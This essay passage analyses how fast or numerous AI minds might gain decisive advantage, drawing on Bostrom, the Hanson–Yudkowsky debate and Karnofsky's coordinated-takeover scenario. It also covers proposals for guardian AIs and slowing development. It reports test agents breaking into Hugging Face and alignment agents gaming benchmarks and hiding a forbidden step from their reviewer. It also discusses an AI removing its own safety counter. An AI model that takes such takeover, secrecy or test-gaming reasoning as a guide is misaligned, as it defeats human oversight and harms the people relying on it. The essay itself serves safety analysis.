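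| 10^4 (ten thousand) | 190 years | 3,300 years |
| 10^6 (a million) | 19,000 years | 330,000 years |
| 10^12 (a trillion) | 19 billion years | 330 billion years |

These figures describe one mind, but its rivals are organisations with many people. A laboratory of 1,000 researchers who each work 2,000 hours a year does about 670,000 hours of work in four months. One mind with k = 30, running day and night, does 88,000 hours in the same period. With k = 10^6 it does 2.9 billion hours, about half as much as all the world's researchers do in that time (UNESCO counted roughly nine million in 2018). The fast mind would beat them on serial speed, but it would need to be faster still or run as several copies to exceed their throughput.

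Four months is only enough time for three rounds of five-week cell experiments, whatever the value of k. The extra thinking is therefore most useful for work done on computers, such as trading, writing software and designing the next AI. AI design matters most to the argument because it could increase the lead.

### How a few months could become decisive

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom looks at past technology races and finds that the leading project was usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next, according to Katja Grace's reading-group guide *Superintelligence 7* (2014). Whether such a lead is decisive depends on how much capability grows in that time. *Superintelligence 6*, another guide in the series, gives Bostrom's three scenarios for the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one lasts months or years,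 and a fast one lasts days or less.

Suppose that two projects follow the same exponential path and one is ahead by a fixed time. The leader is then more capable by a factor of

2^(lead / doubling time).

| Capability doubles every | Value of a four-month lead |
|---|---|
| Year | 1.3 times |
| Month | 16 times |
| Week | 170,000 times |

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so a four-month lead now amounts to roughly a factor of two. Bostrom's case for a single winner depends on growth becoming much faster, so that a project that started just behind the leader could still be far weaker when the leader reached superintelligence. Ord agrees that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap to a rival a few months behind and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. But the minimum generation time he expects also limits the gap.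 If no doubling can take less than a month, a four-month lead can't exceed a factor of 16.

In a guest contribution to *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, giving it the output of a ten-trillion-dollar economy. To gain that advantage over a rival four months behind, it would have to double its capability every nine days. A company that started with $100 billion would need only a hundredfold gain, or a doubling every 18 days with the same lead.

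One commenter objected that a project doesn't need to match the whole economy, because it could concentrate on a small part that matters strategically, such as the armed forces, or steal what others produce. Christiano replied that even a thousandfold gain would leave his team smaller than the world's militaries, and that theft only works for someone who is better at it than everyone else. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company was to start taking theirs. He allowed that a company could rise faster if the world suddenly discovered that AI research was worth far more than it had thought. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might then hold 90%.

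*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* challenges the assumption of fast growth itself and calls Bostrom's arguments for it circular. Bostrom suggests, for example, that an AI might improve suddenly when its developers move it to much more powerful hardware. The critique replies that developers with a promising system would already be using nearly all the hardware they could get. This describes today's AI companies well, since they spend enormous sums on chips. The reply doesn't rule out rapid gains from better software, and the evidence we have seen on those is still too weak to settle the question.

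### Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this for several weeks on a blog in late 2008 and again in person in 2011. Their exchanges appear in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, where "foom" means a very rapid rise in an AI's capabilities. They agreed that machines could transform the world but disagreed about whether the change would be local, with one small project overtaking everyone else.

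Hanson's main historical example is Doug Engelbart, who in the 1960s planned to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, along with video conferencing and hypertext. Few groups have had such a head start on such an important technology. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concludes that good tools need a few big insights and thousands of small ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

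Hanson also lists conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. The gap grows if winning once makes it easier to win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if information leaks, if competitors share standards, or if they need to buy things from each other. He thinks leaks explain why farming and industry spread to many groups, while our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth. He has also argued that a project that keeps its discoveries secret grows more slowly because it gives up the income from selling them.

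Yudkowsky accepted the whole list but added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thinks this explains why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Engelbart's tools made his staff somewhat more productive but couldn't improve their brains.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree about this because they have different views of what intelligence is made of. Yudkowsky thinks it depends mostly on architecture, and that architecture depends on deep insights, which one team could find and keep. Hanson, who worked in AI for nine years, says he never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. Progress since 2008 fits Hanson's view somewhat better, because it has come from hardware, spending and algorithms together, and several companies have stayed close to the leader. But Yudkowsky's prediction is about AI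 systems that can strongly improve themselves, so this progress doesn't test it directly.

People began discussing speed in this debate when they asked what counts as sudden. Yudkowsky pointed out that a two-gigahertz processor can perform about 10^15 sequential steps in a week and 10^19 in a century, so a period that seems short to us could be very long for a machine. Hanson had already objected that a similar comparison doesn't show how easy the improvements are to find.

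Yudkowsky added that his argument didn't need a one-week takeoff and would work equally well with a two-year one. Hanson replied that if people noticed the AI after one year, they might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of. By this point they were arguing about secrecy as much as speed, since a slower AI may have more time to act than a faster one if nobody notices it.

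### If rivals are just as fast

The arithmetic above compares the leader's speed with that of ordinary humans, but against other machines, only the ratio of the two machines' speeds matters. A mind with k = 10^6 is only twice as fast as a rival with k = 500,000, even though people would seem almost motionless to both.

If the rival reaches the same speed four months later, the leader stays 330,000 subjective years ahead, but this is a shrinking share of the total. A year after starting, the leader has done 1.5 times as much thinking as the rival, and after ten years only 1.03 times as much. The leader must therefore achieve something decisive early, such as finding a way to stop the rival or to grow faster than it can.

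Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give some idea of how long a real lead lasts. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of them trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. A year earlier it had put the lag at around a year. A three-month lead equals 7.5 subjective years at k = 30 and 250,000 at k = 10^6. Both of Epoch AI's estimates rely on published models, so they miss any period when a company uses a better model only internally. They are also weak evidence of the gap between two closed companies, which may be shorter.

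A rival that downloads the leader's model needs similar hardware to run it as fast. Bostrom also expects that even a project closely monitoring the leader might take months to switch to the leader's approach. One participant in the *Superintelligence 7* discussion doubted this, because a rival that obtained the code could simply run it. Another replied that the code might not suit the rival's computers, and that the rival might spend a while believing its own method would win.

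The weaker projects could also join forces against the strongest one, but they may not. The second to tenth most powerful countries could in principle gang up on the most powerful one but rarely do.

### Would the leader use its advantage?

Even a small advantage can be enough to dominate, according to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. Its example is the Spanish conquest of the Americas, which the Spanish won without faster or larger brains. Participants in the *Superintelligence 7* discussion disagreed about what the conquest proves. A few hundred men defeated an empire twice, under Cortés and then Pizarro, so luck probably doesn't explain it. But the diseases they brought and large numbers of local allies also helped them. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war between humans.

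*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues from historical cases that one project could win even without a sudden jump in capability. Kokotajlo later added a note saying the argument "made a big mistake".

Nuclear weapons are a less favourable precedent. The United States was the only country to have them for four years, from 1945 until the Soviet Union's first test in 1949, and it did not take over the world. One reader in the same discussion thought it could have done so by attacking Soviet cities. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing most of its factories to the German invasion.

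Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be more willing than a human group to use such an advantage. People are usually averse to risk, so a government would probably not gamble on an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed. An AI that cared only about the average outcome might. Human conspirators also have to worry that their partners will betray them, whereas copies of one AI might share the same goals. These reasons depend on the AI's goals and how well its copies cooperate, so a faster mind with different goals, or one that obeyed its owners, would have no such motive.

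The owners of fast minds might have a decisive advantage, however. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claims in *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, and he describes a race between democracies and authoritarian states. Bostrom also thinks that powerful governments would want to monitor or take over leading projects if they saw an intelligence explosion coming. A country that controls many fast minds could then win, with no single mind in charge.

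### Numbers instead of speed

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems might not need to be faster or cleverer than people to dominate the transition. He imagines an AI, built around 2036, that can do roughly anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. On the estimates he uses, the computers that trained the first one could run several hundred million copies for about a year.

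That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers, which might raise their number to billions. Karnofsky argues that a population this large, with human-level skills, would threaten civilisation if it worked together against us.

In our terms, Karnofsky replaces serial speed with throughput. Three hundred million copies at human speed do as much thinking as 300 copies at a million times human speed, without the heat problems of a very fast mind. The number of copies is less certain. By the estimate we used earlier, all the world's current AI chips could run about 50 million human-equivalent minds, while his figure is for a single developer's computers.

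His argument depends even more on coordination among the AIs. Karnofsky asks readers to assume that the AI systems all want to overthrow humanity and cooperate to do it, and leaves the reasons for other essays. Given that assumption, he says, it doesn't help that many companies and governments have AI, because the contest is between all the AIs and all the humans. The assumption matters because, as Grace notes in *Superintelligence 7*, the copies of an AI could together be far more capable than humanity and still have no strategic advantage, since different people might control them and use them for different ends, as has happened with most technologies.

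Extreme speed would make dominance easier mainly because a single fast mind doesn't need to coordinate with anyone. A large population of slower minds would need common goals or a common commander, and its members would have to communicate without people noticing.

### Markets that move faster than people

In financial markets, machines already act faster than people can respond. The best-known failure is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Staff at the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission described it in a joint report that September.

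At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to account for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, began rapidly trading the contracts among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. By then the contract's price had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

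At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. Many individual shares were still in trouble, and some sold for a cent or for $100,000. Most prices were back to sensible levels by about 3 p.m., and that evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades.

The exchange disputed how much blame the report placed on the large sale, and a trader in London later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market, but neither point changes the timings.

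Regulators responded by adding automatic limits on trading. From June 2010, a move of 10% within five minutes stopped trading in a large company's shares for five minutes. In 2013 regulators replaced this rule with price bands, which block trades too far from a share's recent average price. They also lowered the threshold for halting the whole market, so a 7% fall in the S&P 500 now stops trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020.

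The crash is good evidence that machines can do damage before people understand what is happening, even without intelligence or a plan. The five-second pause worked because people had chosen the rule in advance and a machine applied it. But the trading programs weren't trying to gain power, and none of them ended the day in control of the market. People still owned the exchanges and could undo the trades.

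A pause would also work differently against a planning mind. Five seconds is 58 subjective days at k = 10^6, so the machine would have far more time to think than its supervisors. The pause would help only if it blocked every way the machine could act until people had caught up. An exchange can stop all trading in the contract because every trade passes through its own computers.

Outside markets, people may not know there is anything to pause. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI says it did not find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

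## Could a superhuman mind make the transition safer?

A mind fast enough to overpower its rivals could also use its speed to protect people. At k = 10^6, it would do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day, and it could use some of that time to work on problems its arrival creates, such as new weapons or other AI systems with harmful aims. Several writers have therefore proposed a superhuman mind as a safety measure.

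### The transition guide

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, called such a mind a Transition Guide. He hoped developers would build an AI that wanted to help people and kept that aim as it improved itself. Once it was more capable than any group of humans, it would have to decide how to use its power, and even whether to acquire it. He thought the AI should become superintelligent as fast as possible, provided that power corrupts only humans, not minds in general.

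He expected the guide to become a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for the whole solar system. People could do whatever they liked with their share of it, except harm others against their will. He thought a world of many independent superintelligences would be worse. If attack is easier than defence, one aggressor could destroy the rest. If defence is easier, nobody could rescue the victims of a superintelligence that tortured its own inhabitants. Every additional superintelligence is also another chance to get a bad one. If each has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one among 100 is

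1 − 0.99^100 = 63%.

A Sysop would need the decisive strategic advantage described earlier, so a single mind would still dominate, and the proposal relies on that mind having good aims. Yudkowsky has since become far less hopeful, as the title of his later book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows.

### Which danger should come first?

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) argued that if superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it eventually, so we will have to face its risks anyway. But a friendly superintelligence could protect us from other dangers, such as weapons made with advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, we have to survive its dangers without that help, and still face those of superintelligence. Bostrom concluded that we should develop superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

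We can write this as a calculation. Let s be the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe, and n the chance that nanotechnology does so without a superintelligence to prevent it. If nanotechnology comes first, the total risk is

1 − (1 − n) × (1 − s).

If superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger, the total risk is only s, the risk from superintelligence itself. If s is 20% and n, the risk from the other danger, is 10%, the total is 20%, compared with 28% if both dangers must be faced.

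With these invented figures, developing superintelligence first is safer if s is the same either way. If haste raised s above 28%, it would no longer be safer. If waiting gave researchers time to halve s from 20% to 10%, the total risk with nanotechnology first would be 19%, slightly less than the 20% risk of going ahead at once. The argument therefore depends on how much extra time would reduce the risk from superintelligence, which nobody has measured.

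Bostrom also thought a superintelligence could help define its own task. Its designers could ask it to estimate what we would want if we had thought about a question for a very long time. But it would have to want to answer honestly, so he considered its initial goal extremely important. He argued that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly, because changing its goal would make it less likely to achieve the one it already had.

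### An AI nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a more limited system in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). This AI would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would control many robots and have access to worldwide surveillance. It would prevent dangerous technologies, help to end disease and scarcity, and avoid anything a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it. It would also have strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence, and would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

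Goertzel's 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, considers an AI that would delay the singularity while people work out what kind of superintelligence they want. It also considers a version that would prevent the singularity forever. Goertzel wants humans to have 200 years to do this thinking themselves, although a mind with k = 10^6 could do 200 years of thinking in under two hours.

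He argues that nobody can halt technological progress, and that small groups will be able to do more and more damage while governments find it harder to stop them. He also thinks a nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that reliably stays friendly while it redesigns itself. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon dispute this last claim, arguing that a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building a friendly superintelligence.

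Goertzel is probably right that a goal is easier to preserve in a system that hardly changes. But the designers still have to choose the right goal, and they would be giving the system control of the world. He accepts that the nanny might misinterpret its instructions, including the instruction to listen when people correct it. He also accepts that the nanny would require either unprecedented cooperation between governments or one group imposing it on everyone else.

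### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how much of managing the transition we can leave to AI. They expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. The cost of running a model with a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows less than 5% a year.

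Suppose AI and humans contribute equally to research at the start of a year. If both trends continue, AI contributes 25 times as much by the end of the year, and total research effort has risen 13-fold. This doesn't mean 13 times as much progress, because experiments still take time.

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years to show what a century of progress in a decade would feel like. In their version, the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after it starts the Manhattan Project. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a quite different and much riskier decision.

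People wouldn't think any faster during a decade that contained a century's worth of technological progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare such a decade to a century of normal progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. A politician elected for four years would have to deal with 40 years' worth of new technology.

### What can wait for better AI?

If we expect superintelligence soon, it makes sense to leave some problems to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of searching for new drugs by hand, which will matter little once AI can do it much faster. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, because they expect it to arrive late, when much better AI can help.

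Other problems may arise before the AI that could solve them exists. For example, a group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. A later superintelligence could be clever enough to restore democracy, but the group would control that superintelligence. AI might also become good at spreading false beliefs before it becomes good at helping people resist them.

Some choices are also much easier to make early. Treaties take years to negotiate, and the last major space treaty has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. Countries are already setting rules for autonomous weapons. The people in office when superintelligence arrives will decide how to use it.

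Agreements to share power may be possible only while nobody knows who will win. A country with a 20% chance of controlling all the world's resources after an intelligence explosion would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% share, since even that would make it enormously rich. Once it has won, it no longer has this reason to share, and more thinking can't recreate the uncertainty that made the agreement attractive.

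Sometimes it is best to delay a problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement not to send probes to settle other star systems yet, so that people have time to consult better AI about who should own those systems.

### When does speed help?

For a superhuman mind to make the transition safer, four things have to be true:

1. People can trust its aims.
2. People can check its advice.
3. Institutions can act on that advice in time.
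4. The mind arrives before the worst dangers.

Speed doesn't improve a mind's aims, and a mind with bad aims could use its speed to plan further ahead before anyone noticed. But AI could speed up research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The best evidence for this so far comes from an experiment in August 2026.

### Automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and shared their results. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training a small model on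 one chip.

The researchers scored each model on three to five benchmarks for the behaviour. On each benchmark, the share of the safety gap that a method closed was

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score),

where 1 is a perfect score. A rise from 0.6 to 0.9 therefore closed 75% of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability.

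Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. These methods also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison strongly favours the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates the score because some of the variation between attempts is luck. Chen and colleagues also say that it isn't a direct comparison.

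Faster thinking would have been of limited help. An agent that trains a model for 30 minutes at a time can make at most 12 attempts in 6.4 hours. Even if it thought a trillion times faster, each run would still take 30 minutes on the same chip.

A monitoring system also found the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38, and it may have missed other cases. Some agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, some built training data to imitate the benchmarks, and others hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. The reviewer that approved each method was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have overlooked the same problems the agents did.

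Another Anthropic study from 2026 found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. This is a reason to be cautious about using large groups of agents for safety research.

The August results are good evidence that AI can speed up alignment work when success can be tested, but much weaker evidence about whether we could trust a superhuman mind. Chen and colleagues chose these ten problems partly because public benchmarks for them already existed. They contrast this work with harder tasks, such as supervising an AI whose work people can't judge or finding information that a model has but doesn't reveal.

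### Checking advice and acting on it

Speed can make advice harder to check. GPT-6 Astra already writes about 12 times as fast as an adult reads, so one person would need 12 days without a break to read what one copy writes in a day. A mind with k = 10^6 could support a recommendation with centuries of reasoning.

Some answers, such as mathematical proofs and forecasts, are much easier to check than to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that an AI could earn trust on such questions and that people might then rely on it for harder ones. But a good record at forecasting elections doesn't show that an AI will give honest advice about its own successor, especially if it stands to gain from that advice.

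People may also trust the wrong advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted about two months. This is encouraging if the AI tells the truth, but an AI might use the same skill to spread false beliefs. People who know this may stubbornly ignore even good advice.

Even advice that everyone trusts can't help until institutions act on it. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, British and American civil servants in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the best publicly available AI models in 2025. Governments can prepare by training staff and changing the rules that limit access. They could also agree on an event that marks the start of the intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers, so that people don't keep waiting for a clearer sign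 while AI gradually improves. Axios notes that workers must decide when to trust systems that change faster than institutions can evaluate them.

### Will protection or danger speed up more?

AI can protect us from a danger only if the protection is in use before the danger arrives. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, recommends deliberately speeding up protective uses of AI, such as forecasting tools, automated safety research, better computer security and systems that detect new diseases early. Developers could collect the data these tools need, create tests for them or give them more computing power. When AI is improving rapidly, getting a protective tool a few months sooner could be enough to have it ready before the danger it addresses.

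Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the creation of risks more than their reduction. AI capabilities could advance faster than safety research, and much faster than companies and governments can think about what to do. Larger jumps between models would also give society less chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful ones cause. One AI with bad aims might corrupt all its successors.

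Faster research can make an attack arrive before the defence against it, even if the defence would have come first at today's speed. Suppose a dangerous hacking tool needs 30 months of research at today's speed. A defence against it needs 20 months of research, but organisations then take six months to install it.

| Speed of research | Defence in use after | Hacking tool ready after |
|---|---|---|
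| Today's speed | 26 months | 30 months |
| 2 times faster | 16 months | 15 months |
| 10 times faster | 8 months | 3 months |
| A trillion times faster | 6 months | 79 microseconds |

The defence comes first only if research is less than about 1.7 times as fast as it is now. With research ten times faster, organisations would have to install the defence in under a month. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt include such obstacles in their plan, and suggest building easier software and preparing institutions to adopt it quickly.

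Ord agrees with Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt more than their recommendations suggest, and he cites their paper in support of his warning. Protective tools have an important advantage because one group can often build them without anyone else's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually requires agreement. But some of these tools can also do harm, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that better ways to coordinate could help a small group take and keep power.

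### Slowing the transition

The other way to keep protection ahead of danger is to slow AI development. This idea gained prominence in 2026 with the July letter "Pacing the Frontier" and a September essay by Amodei. *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, a commentary in Scientific American, goes further and calls for a complete stop until there has been a proper discussion of safety.

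Ord lists several milder restrictions on self-improvement. Companies or governments could limit how much capability rises each month, require pauses at certain levels, or ban particular methods. In the hacking example, limiting research to 1.6 times today's speed would keep the defence ahead.

Yudkowsky proposed an automatic version in 2001. If an AI normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself a day, a counter could stop further self-improvement after 50,000 improvements without the programmers' approval, and shut the system down at 51,000. The counter would have to check the total after every improvement, because a fast machine could change a lot in an hour. He called this a makeshift safeguard. An AI that understood its own code might remove the counter unless it agreed with the reason for it, so even this limit eventually depends on the AI's aims.

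MacAskill and Moorhouse consider three ways to slow the fastest period of change. A country with a large lead could give up some of it to proceed more carefully, and could offer to share the benefits so that its rivals had less reason to race. Governments could require safety tests before release. Developers could also speed up AI research now, which would leave fewer easy software improvements for later and spread the change over a longer period. However, the early dangers would then arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare for them.

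Opponents of a slowdown argue that it would give the lead to whoever refused to take part. Goertzel wrote in 2011 that if the United States stopped developing AI, China and Russia would see an opportunity rather than an example to follow. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that regulation would probably need international agreement to work. The opponents' objection is strong against one country stopping alone, but much weaker against an agreement that all the leading countries can verify.

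Others object that delay would also do harm. Bostrom pointed out in a 2003 paper that superintelligence could cure diseases and end poverty, so people would suffer and die while they waited for it. Researchers may also need further progress in AI to learn how to control it, so a complete stop could delay that too. The August experiment gives this some support, because its agents needed a capable model. But that model already exists, and researchers could keep using it for safety work while pausing the training of more powerful ones.

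AI could also make a slowdown easier to agree on. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest AI inspectors that check whether countries comply with a treaty without revealing those countries' other secrets. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, and it would have to be ready before the race became too fast to stop.
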